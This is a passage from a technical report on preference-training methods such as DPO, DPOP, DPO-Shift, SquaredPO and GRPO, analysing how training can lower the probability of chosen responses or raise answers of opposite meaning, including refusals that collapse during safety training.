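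Another reason the SFT term might do worse on this dataset is that it trained the model to reproduce the chosen response even when both sampled responses complied with a dangerous request. Based on the refusal rates, very roughly a fifth to a quarter of Llama's pairs are of this kind. Filtering removes many of them. A developer could get some of the same benefit by applying the SFT term only where the chosen response is a refusal, but the experiment didn't include this.

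### DPOP

The SFT term keeps pushing even if the chosen response has already become more likely. Pal and colleagues designed DPOP, short for DPO-Positive, to step in only when that response falls below its starting probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[M(\pi) - M(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mu \max\!\left(0,\ \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}\right)\right]\right)$$

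Suppose the chosen log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected one by 10. The margin grows by 8, so the DPO loss decreases. With $\mu = 5$, DPOP subtracts $5 \times 2 = 10$ from this gain, leaving $-2$, so its loss is higher than at the start. If the chosen log-probability had risen by 2 instead, the extra term would be zero and the DPOP loss would equal the DPO loss.

While the penalty is active, the chosen response's log-probability has a weight of $1 + \mu$ and the rejected response's has a weight of 1. The chosen response's probability then rises if $\langle g_+, g_-\rangle$ is smaller than $(1+\mu)\|g_+\|^2$. In the example with two gradients, any $\mu$ above 1 is enough. Razin and colleagues cover such weights in their Proposition 2 but did not include DPOP in the refusal experiment, so their results don't show whether DPOP would have kept the models refusing.

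The Persona runs give some reason to doubt that DPOP would prevent flips. At step 5 of training OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained a lot of probability in all eight runs. In at least four of them, "No" was also more likely than at the start, so DPOP's extra term would have been zero at that point.

### Why the opposite answer can still rise

Suppose training changes the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39. The probability of the chosen answer, "No", hasn't changed, so this isn't displacement by the usual definition. But the opposite answer, "Yes", is almost four times as likely, because it gained all the probability that "Never" lost. A lower limit on the probability of "No" caps "Yes" at whatever is left over, which helps only if "No" is already close to certain.

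For long responses, the cap has little practical effect. With the SFT term, the log-probability of Llama's chosen responses rose by 28.6 on average. An increase of that size makes a response about $3 \times 10^{12}$ times more likely, but a refusal that starts at a log-probability of −60 still has a probability of only about $2 \times 10^{-14}$ after the same increase. Other responses, some of which may be harmful, share the rest.

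If the SFT term protects refusals, it must be because training on one refusal also makes many others more likely. The term changes the log-probability of any other response $z$ at a rate of $\lambda\langle g_+, g_z\rangle$, where $g_z$ is the gradient of that log-probability. This rate is probably positive for a paraphrase of the refusal, but it could also be positive for an answer with the opposite meaning that uses much of the same wording.

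### Weakening the push against the rejected response

*DPO-Shift* leaves the chosen response's term alone and multiplies the rejected one by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - f\,\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

If both log-probabilities fall by 10, the margin doesn't change and neither does the DPO loss. With $f = 0.95$, the expression inside $\sigma$ changes by $\beta(-10 + 9.5)$, so the loss rises. With $f$ above 1, the loss falls when both log-probabilities fall by the same amount. Llama 3-8B trained with $f = 1.05$ soon produced unreadable text.

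The method also has a drawback, which Theorem 2.1 of *DPO-Shift* quantifies. Compared with one DPO update, one update with the factor $f$ changes the average chosen log-probability by an extra $(1-f)u_1$ and a smoothed measure of accuracy on the pairs by an extra $(1-f)u_2$. Apart from positive weights, $u_1$ is the average of the inner product $\langle g_+, g_-\rangle$ and $u_2$ is the average of the difference $\langle g_+, g_-\rangle - \|g_-\|^2$. For Llama 3-8B after SFT, the inner product was positive on 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs and the difference was negative on 81.7%. Lowering $f$ therefore tends to support the chosen response but weaken learning of the comparison. For pairs with a negative inner product, however, it removes some of the upward push on the chosen response.

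The results show how little the chosen response's probability can reveal about quality. On UltraFeedback's held-out chosen responses, a model trained with $f = 0.95$ gave each token an average probability of about 22%, compared with 5% for DPO (these are geometric means). Yet on MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers from 1 to 10, the same setting did no better than DPO:

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
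|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| $f = 0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| $f = 0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| $f = 0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| $f$ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Of the 16 settings, 7 beat DPO for Llama and 3 for Qwen, so some of the gains may be due to luck in choosing the setting. *DPO-Shift* also reports wins in direct comparisons with DPO, but the judge had to consider how close each answer was to a reference answer from the dataset, which favours a method designed to keep such answers likely. None of these tests checks for answers with the opposite meaning.

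Other methods limit the rejected response's influence only in some cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues weakened the push against responses that were already very unlikely, and image captions improved. *ACPO* places asymmetric constraints on the chosen and rejected responses in models that process images and text. Both address the concern that DPO keeps lowering a response's probability long after it has become negligible. However, better captions or steadier rewards for chosen responses don't show that opposite answers stayed rare.

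### Changing the drift penalty

SquaredPO, the method of Pipano and colleagues, starts from the penalty for drifting away from the reference model. They replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a more general f-divergence,

$$D_f = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(t_y), \qquad t_y = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $f$ is now a function. The ratio $t_y$ is 1 if a response has kept its reference probability. The usual derivation then gives the loss $-\ln\sigma\big(\beta[f'(t_+) - f'(t_-)]\big)$, where $t_+$ and $t_-$ are the ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The choice $f(t) = t\ln t$ gives back DPO.

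This choice explains the limit of $1/e$ described earlier, for a problem that penalises drift only on responses in the data. The number $1/e$ is where $t\ln t$ has its minimum. Moving a response's ratio from 1 down to $1/e$ reduces the penalty, and nothing in the problem penalises the responses that receive the probability. Pipano and colleagues prove the same for other functions:

| Method | $f(t)$ | Minimum at $t =$ |
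|---|---|---|
| DPO | $t\ln t$ | 0.37 |
| χPO | $\frac{1}{2}(t-1)^2 + t\ln t$ | 0.57 |
| SquaredPO | $\frac{1}{2}(\ln t)^2$ | 1 |

They therefore require the minimum to be at 1 or above. This is necessary to avoid the forced fall, but they haven't shown that it is sufficient. With the minimum at exactly 1, the bound ensures only that responses in the data don't end up above their reference probability. It doesn't rule out their falling far below it.

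For SquaredPO the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\ln t_+}{t_+} - \frac{\ln t_-}{t_-}\right]\right).$$

Dividing by the ratio works like a $\beta$ that grows as a response becomes less likely. Pipano and colleagues suggest that this strengthens the pull back towards the reference model when the chosen response becomes less likely. The formula also points to another explanation, that a pair may stop affecting training after a much smaller change. Suppose the chosen log-probability stays fixed and $\beta = 0.01$, as in their experiments. To bring the DPO loss down to 0.007, the rejected log-probability must fall by 500. With SquaredPO, a fall of 4.7 is enough, and after that the pair has little further effect on training.

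In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries. The chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling through the fourth under DPO and only 4.21% under SquaredPO. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those of the original model, and preferred the trained model's in this percentage of cases:

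| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

SquaredPO avoided the damage that DPO did in later epochs, but its summaries were hardly better than those of the untrained model, which would score 50. DPO did at least as well as SquaredPO when it was stopped after one epoch. The researchers used settings that are standard for DPO, so tuning them might improve SquaredPO. DPO with a larger $\beta$ would also be a useful comparison, because it too would weaken the push sooner.

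The three-token example shows why the condition isn't sufficient. The probability of "Yes" stays at 0.10 in ending A and rises to 0.91 in ending B. Ending C is the case above, where it rises to 0.39 while "No" stays at 0.60. With $\beta = 0.1$, the losses on the pair are:

| Loss | Ending A | Ending B | Ending C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.537 |
| DPO with SFT term ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 0.649 | 0.879 | 0.589 |
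| DPOP ($\mu = 5$) | 0.626 | 1.219 | 0.537 |
| DPO-Shift ($f = 0.95$) | 0.629 | 0.634 | 0.545 |
| SquaredPO | 0.533 | 0.0002 | 0.00004 |

The SFT term and DPOP clearly penalise ending B, and DPO-Shift penalises it slightly. SquaredPO has a far lower loss for ending B than for ending A, because the rejected answer has fallen to a thirtieth of its starting probability. If SquaredPO keeps a model away from ending B, it must do so through the path that training takes. All five losses are lower for ending C than for ending A, although "Yes" is almost four times as likely in C. The probability of "Yes" affects these losses only through how much probability is left for the chosen and rejected answers.

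### Combining SFT and DPO in one problem

Stable Preference Optimization, by Jian and colleagues, treats SFT as a condition that the model must keep meeting during DPO. They divide the parameters into the model's original weights, $\phi$, and a small set of added weights, $\theta$. Ideally, $\phi$ would always minimise the SFT loss for the current $\theta$. Solving that problem exactly at every step would take too long, so the method works as follows:

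1. Copy $\phi$ and improve the copy with a few steps of SFT.
2. Use the copy's SFT loss as an estimate of $\mathcal{L}^*_{\text{SFT}}$, the lowest loss attainable with the current $\theta$.
3. Update both sets of weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \mathcal{L}^*_{\text{SFT}}\big) + \gamma \max\big(0,\ \|g_-\| - \|g_+\|\big).$$

The middle term penalises the model for being worse at SFT than it could be. The last term, with strength $\gamma$, penalises a rejected response whose gradient is longer than that of the chosen one. A small DPO update can lower the chosen response's probability only if the rejected response has the longer gradient, so this penalty directly discourages the condition for a fall. Jian and colleagues present it as a guard against a rise in the rejected response's probability, but that would require the opposite inequality.

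On GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics problems, plain DPO did worse than the SFT stage before it, while the new method did better:

| Accuracy (%) | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Stable Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 44.3 | 35.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 50.5 | 49.6 | 54.4 |

This comparison doesn't show which of the two additions helped. Jian and colleagues note that training can go well even when the gradient condition doesn't hold, which suggests the SFT part may matter more.

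They also came closer than most to testing which answers gain probability. In their experiment with "11 × 12 = ?", DPO raised the probability of the answer that was most likely before training, even though it wasn't among the chosen answers. They report that training was more stable with their method. But the experiment used only one prompt and one small model, and a wrong product doesn't have the opposite meaning of the right one.

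### Steady chosen responses, damaged behaviour

Length normalisation, which divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, can also help keep the chosen response's probability from falling, but only when that response is the shorter one. In the birdhouse example, the chosen response has 210 tokens and the rejected one has 425, so the chosen response gets about twice the rejected one's weight. In the crab bisque example, the chosen response has 508 tokens and the rejected one has 16, so the chosen response gets about a thirtieth of the rejected one's weight and its probability is more likely to fall.

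Yuan's November 2026 study, described earlier, combined length-normalised DPO with an SFT term. This prevented most of the fall in the chosen responses' probability, but accuracy at sorting questions into categories still dropped by 30 points. The correct category labels were missing from the preference pairs, and neither the SFT term nor the normalisation directly protects answers that are missing from those pairs.

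### Choosing a remedy in practice

For safety training, the best-supported choice is to pair refusals with compliant answers. Developers can do this by labeling each response as a refusal or not, without calculating CHES scores. The data should also include harmless requests for which the chosen answer is helpful, because the model may otherwise learn to refuse too much. If the model rarely complies with dangerous requests, the compliant answers can come from another model.

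If pairs of two refusals have to stay in the dataset, it is reasonable to add an SFT term on the chosen refusals. This is simple, and it prevented the fall in refusals in both models that Razin and colleagues tested. The SFT term should exclude compliant answers to dangerous requests, even if they were preferred in their pairs. A lower learning rate or fewer updates may also help, though nobody has isolated their effect on refusals.

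Developers have less reason to choose DPO-Shift, SquaredPO or Stable Preference Optimization to prevent flips, though these methods may be worth using for other reasons, such as robustness over several epochs. Razin and colleagues tried only one alternative loss, IPO, on "No" over "Never", and OLMo's flip was at least as strong with it as with DPO. Developers still need the checks on opposite answers described earlier, whichever method they use.

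The direct evidence for filtering and the SFT term comes from two small models from 2024 and about 370 training prompts. It doesn't show how either remedy would affect flips in a large mixed dataset, or whether the two work better together. A first test of the other methods would need little compute. It could repeat the single-prompt experiment on OLMo-1B with each loss and record the total probability of all affirmative answers after every update. The papers that introduced DPO-Shift, SquaredPO and Stable Preference Optimization don't report such a test.

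## What do flips show about the limits of pairwise comparisons?

A pair that compares "No" with "Never" contains no information about "Yes", and changing the loss doesn't add any. But almost all training data leave out most possible answers, and most training doesn't reverse a model's answers, so this gap alone doesn't show that comparisons are too poor a signal to train a model on.

### What a comparison can measure

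In the Bradley–Terry model (1952), how often raters prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If 73% of raters prefer "No" to "Never", the difference in reward is $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. Rewards of 2 and 1 fit this result, and so do 102 and 101. Comparisons therefore determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an added constant, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against treating a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

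The constant does not matter within a prompt, because in the RLHF solution it multiplies the weight of every response by the same number, which then cancels. The missing reward for "Yes" is the real gap, since −3 fits the comparisons of "No" and "Never" exactly as well as +4. Comparing "Yes" with either of the other two would be enough to place it relative to both. But a prompt has a practically unlimited number of possible responses, so any dataset leaves nearly all of them uncompared, and their rewards depend on how the model generalizes.

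Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, even when their order is consistent. Suppose 73% of raters prefer "No" to "Never", 73% prefer "Never" to "Yes" and 73% prefer "No" to "Yes". In the model, a 73% preference means a reward difference of about 1. The first two differences add up to 2, so 88% of raters should prefer "No" to "Yes". No set of rewards fits all three results. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this mismatch over triples of responses and shows that a larger model can't remove it. The mismatch is a limit of DPO, but it can't explain the Persona flips, because some set of rewards always fits a single pair.

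A model can also learn to rank answers correctly without learning to produce correct ones. In their later study of reward models, Razin and colleagues used the DPO loss to train Pythia-1B on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. On new graphs, the model ranked a valid cycle above an invalid one 99.3% of the time, but it never produced a valid cycle.

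### Why the reference model doesn't hold "Yes" in place

The DPO loss uses only the ratio of the reference model's probabilities for the two answers in the pair, here "No" and "Never", so the reference probability of "Yes" does not affect the loss separately. For example, a reference model that gives "No", "Never" and "Yes" probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 has the same ratio as one that gives them 0.06, 0.03 and 0.91. Any trained model would therefore have the same DPO loss with either reference, although the second reference nearly always answers "Yes".

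*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves that if a model minimizes the DPO loss, multiplying the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt by the same factor keeps the loss at its minimum. This holds however the freed probability is divided among other responses.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) considers datasets in which no response appears in more than one pair. If a model can adjust each response's probability separately, some of the models with the lowest loss give almost all their probability to responses outside the data. A larger $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a solution but doesn't rule it out.

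### What the data permit and what training does

These results describe which models can achieve a low loss, but they don't show that training will produce a bad one. The reference model still matters because training starts from it, and a short run may end close to it.

The same pair can also lead to different results depending on which parts of the model training can change. If the hidden embedding is frozen, training only on "No" over "Never" must make "No" more likely, even with the same loss and data as a run that flips. In the Persona experiments, Gemma often flipped without SFT and rarely after it. The pair didn't rank "Yes" in either case, so the difference must come from the model's state when DPO began.

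SFT data don't include most responses either, but a low SFT loss on a short answer limits the probability of every other answer. If the SFT loss for "No" is below 0.05, "No" has a probability above 95%, so "Yes" has less than 5%. A low DPO loss for preferring "No" to "Never" doesn't limit the probability of "Yes" in this way. For long responses, even SFT barely limits the alternatives, because the chosen text remains very unlikely.

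Comparing every relevant response doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and perfect optimization. The model being trained is too restricted to match all the reward differences, so how often each pair occurs in the data determines whether DPO moves the model in the desired direction, in the opposite direction, or not at all. The failure comes from combining a restricted model with a loss that gives more weight to common pairs, not from a lack of information in the data.

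A flip therefore happens only when the data don't rule out the opposite answer and training raises that answer's probability. Developers can try to prevent either condition.

### Does a separate reward model solve the problem?

RLHF with a separate reward model has one clear advantage over DPO on a fixed dataset, which is that the reward model scores new responses that the model writes during training. If "Yes" becomes more likely, the model writes it more often, and a low score lowers its probability again. The drift penalty also applies to "Yes".

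The protection is only as good as the score, however. Suppose the reward model gives "No" a reward of 2 and "Never" a reward of 1, which fits the comparisons above. With $\beta = 1$ and reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the best solution depends on the reward for "Yes" as follows:

| Reward for "Yes" | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
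| 4 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

All three reward models fit the data on "No" and "Never" equally well. With the third, reinforcement learning would produce a flip even if it optimized its objective perfectly.

A reward model's training loss is also a margin loss, as Yuan and colleagues point out, and the geometry that causes flips in DPO could affect its scores too. An explicit reward model usually computes the score as the inner product of a trained vector $u$ with the hidden embedding of the whole response. Suppose these embeddings are $(-1, 0)$ for "No", $(-2, 0.5)$ for "Never" and $(1, 0)$ for "Yes", as in the earlier two-dimensional example. If $u$ starts at zero and only $u$ can change, training on "No" over "Never" moves it along $(1, -0.5)$. When $u$ reaches $(1, -0.5)$, the scores are −1 for "No", −2.25 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes", so the model ranks "No" above "Never" as trained but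 scores the opposite answer highest.

These vectors are invented, and a real reward model learns from thousands of pairs, many of which might include an unwanted "Yes" as the rejected answer. The explicit reward models that Razin and colleagues trained on Persona ranked new wordings of agreement and disagreement perfectly. But the training pairs already compared agreement with disagreement, so the test doesn't show how a reward model would score "Yes" if it were trained only to prefer "No" over "Never". In a broader test with six language models, explicit reward models generalized better than implicit ones to paraphrased and translated responses, but not from general instructions to mathematics and code.

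A separate reward model makes the gap easier to find because developers can check how it scores "Yes" before they train anything else. *reWordBench* (2025) tests whether reward models give similar scores to inputs with the same meaning. A check for flips would instead need responses with similar wording and opposite meanings. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) searches for responses that a reward model scores wrongly and trains it on corrected examples. This made the reward model more robust without reducing its performance on ordinary test data.

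Fisch and colleagues use a reward model without reinforcement learning. For any two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, they train the language model to match the difference between their rewards, using the loss

$$\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]\right)^2.$$

Nobody needs to have compared the two responses in a pair, so "No" and "Yes" can form a pair even if the human data contain only "No" and "Never". If the responses are varied enough, this loss has the same solution as RLHF. In Fisch and colleagues' experiments, the method performed about as well as DPO and IPO when the preference data were unbiased, and better when the data were biased. They also propose training against several plausible reward models and maximizing the worst-case improvement, which could help if those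 models score "Yes" differently.

### Sampling once and sampling throughout

In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from the model they trained, but only once, before training. When the model began to comply with dangerous requests, it was still learning from pairs it had produced while it mostly refused. The collapse in refusals therefore doesn't rule out that learning from a model's own responses could help if they were sampled during training.

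Sampling new answers during training would have changed the data. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, only 2% of the pairs sampled for that request contain one refusal and one compliant answer. If its refusal rate drops to 60%, that share rises to 48%. So comparisons that penalize compliance become more common as the model starts to comply.

How quickly this helps depends on how often developers resample. Standard online DPO runs in rounds, with new responses for each round. The failed refusal training lasted only about a dozen updates, so a first round of that length would have done the same damage before any new pairs arrived. Online DPO also usually makes the latest model the reference for the next round. After a bad round, the new reference would refuse less, and training on the new comparisons would have to correct it. Razin and colleagues did not repeat the refusal experiment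 with fresh samples, so how well this would work is unknown.

Sampling can also miss unlikely answers. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.10, 43% of groups of eight samples contain no "Yes". At a probability of 0.50, that share falls to 0.4%. A harmful answer with a probability of one in a thousand is absent from 99% of groups. Repeated sampling should therefore be much better at stopping a large flip than at preventing a small one.

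### Falling probabilities in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples throughout training. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and each response receives a reward, often 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. With $\mu$ and $s$ for the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, response $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

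If the reward depends only on whether the model refused, a group of eight refusals causes no update, while DPO would push the probabilities of any two of them apart. This benefit disappears if a reward model gives the refusals slightly different scores, because dividing by $s$ makes tiny differences as influential as large ones.

Correct answers can still lose probability under GRPO. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and kept the problems with both correct and wrong answers. For each problem, they applied a single GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model. The log-probability of the correct answers often rose very little, and for some problems it fell. The researchers call both outcomes "lazy likelihood displacement", whereas this report uses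 "displacement" only when the probability falls.

The worst cases were problems where the wrong answers were nearly right, or had the right result in the wrong format. Much as in DPO, correct and wrong answers share many steps and have similar hidden embeddings, so lowering the probability of the wrong answers also affects the correct ones. Sampling fresh answers from the model doesn't prevent this, because its right and wrong answers are often alike.

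Removing the penalty on wrong answers made the probability of correct answers rise much more on most problems. But when Deng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, its average performance was 1.3% lower than with ordinary GRPO. Reducing the penalty only on the tokens where it most lowered the probability of correct answers worked better than either method.

The effect can be much worse over a long run. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine. From about step 60 to step 120 of one run, the probability of correct responses declined slowly while the reward kept rising. The probability then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. When they tested single updates from late in training, the correct responses to more than half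 of the questions became less likely.

By step 140 of these runs, about 60% of the wrong responses opened with a query that found the same documents as a correct response, and GRPO penalized that query along with the wrong answer. Training became stable when Deng and colleagues penalized falls in probability only on the tokens responsible for them. Average performance on seven benchmarks was 45% higher than with plain GRPO for the 3-billion-parameter model and 37% higher for the 7-billion-parameter model.

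This was a collapse rather than a flip, because the model began to produce random tokens, not answers with the opposite meaning, before training failed completely. The reward was still rising during the slow decline, so a falling probability can accompany real improvement. These studies show that displacement doesn't depend on human comparisons or on old data. Any method that lowers the probability of responses similar to good ones can cause it.

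### Where negative examples help

Penalizing a bad response moves probability to other responses, and whether this helps depends on what they are. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that if a model has concentrated its probability on a few tokens, penalizing one of them moves probability mainly to the others in that group. Penalizing "Never" is therefore safe if the others are "No" and "no", but not if the main alternative is "Yes", which has the opposite meaning.

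Results from reasoning tasks are consistent with this. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports good results from training only on wrong answers, which shifted probability to other plausible answers that the model already favoured. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that this works when a model is already strong at a task. On logic tasks where the model was weak, training only on correct answers did better. But *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that training on either kind of answer alone damaged reasoning, so training only on wrong answers doesn't consistently help, even in mathematics and similar fields.

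Positive examples also have a limit when they come from the model's own samples, because a model that hardly ever gives the right answer produces few correct samples to reinforce. According to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), GRPO mostly raised the probability of correct solutions that were already likely and almost never raised that of the rarest ones.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied whole training runs instead of single updates. At each checkpoint, they calculated whether the push towards good responses and the push against bad ones moved the model closer to the answers it gave at the end of training.

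In DPO, on prompts like those in the training data, most of the model's movement towards its final answers came from the push towards chosen responses. On prompts from a different dataset, this was true only early in training. Later, the push against rejected responses moved the model towards its final answers, while the push towards chosen ones moved it away. In GRPO and in PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, the push against bad responses consistently opposed the movement towards the final answers, which may help the model keep exploring alternatives.

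The risk of flips seems highest in the late stage of DPO on unfamiliar prompts, because the model learns from rejected responses what to avoid but not what to write instead. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues measured general answer quality, not reversals of meaning. They found that quality fell when they removed either push during the stage when that push worked against the final answers.

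### Collecting more than a comparison

The easiest improvement is to choose a more useful rejected response. In the three-token example, the DPO loss for "No" over "Never" can't distinguish good training (ending A) from a flip (ending B). For "No" over "Yes", with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.68 in ending A and rises to 0.93 in ending B. This pair doesn't constrain the probability of "Never", but that is a much smaller problem.

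The experiments support this choice, since neither training on "Yes" over "No" in the Persona runs nor training on human-labelled pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer led to a flip. But many questions have no single opposite answer, and the pairs can't include every bad answer. They must also be varied enough to teach fine distinctions. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a reward model may learn only crude distinctions if every rejected response is obviously bad.

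Ratings of single responses can show that two responses are equally good, which pairs can't express. If raters give two refusals 9 out of 10 each, there is no reason to push either down. A reward model can learn such ratings by minimizing the squared error between its score and the rating. Some training methods, such as KTO, also treat each response as good or bad by itself, so they would push two acceptable refusals up. Using single responses would remove the comparisons that dominated the refusal experiment, but the data would still lack ratings for some responses. Raters may also use the scale differently, while a comparison only requires them to pick the better answer.

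A ranked list covers more responses per prompt than a pair does. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) argues that a pair discards the strength of a preference and ignores other good responses to the same prompt. A list such as "No", "Never", "Yes" would rank "Yes" below both of the other answers. But lists, like pairs, don't specify how likely the responses they leave out should be, and the model that Li and colleagues saw answering almost everything with "textt" had been trained on ranked lists.

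Scores for how much better one response is solve a different problem. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method can reliably find the model people like best from comparisons alone. A model might fix a factual error on one prompt but write in a worse style on another, and a list of winners doesn't show which change matters more. Even near-unanimous agreement doesn't show this, since everyone may agree about a trivial improvement. They therefore collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for the better response. Models trained with these judgments did better on Arena-Hard than models trained on comparisons alone. Such scores could help a developer give more weight to avoiding a dangerous answer than to polishing a refusal, if someone has scored the dangerous answer.

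### When a chosen response should become less likely

Preference training works well often enough that developers have used DPO in large projects, including Llama 3 and OLMo, and much of the displacement may be benign. If what pairwise comparisons leave unspecified were enough to cause flips, people would have observed far more failures.

A fall in the chosen response's probability can be the right outcome. The rater may have picked the better of two mediocre answers, and a well-trained model should give a better answer than either. Yuan and colleagues similarly note that when pairs are sampled from a model still in training, it is unclear how the probability of either response should change.

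The RLHF solution shows exactly when the chosen response should gain. Its log-probability changes by

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y^+)}{\beta} - \ln Z(x), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

so it rises only if its reward is above $\beta \ln Z(x)$, a kind of average over everything the reference model might write. Suppose the chosen answer has a reward of 1, the rejected one 0 and a third, excellent answer 3, with reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. With $\beta = 1$, the best solution gives them 0.33, 0.12 and 0.55. The chosen answer loses about a quarter of its probability, and users get better answers.

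If the third answer were dangerous, with a reward of −3, the best solution would instead raise the chosen answer's probability to 0.73. The preference pair is the same in both cases. $Z(x)$ differs between them, but it cancels in the derivation of DPO.
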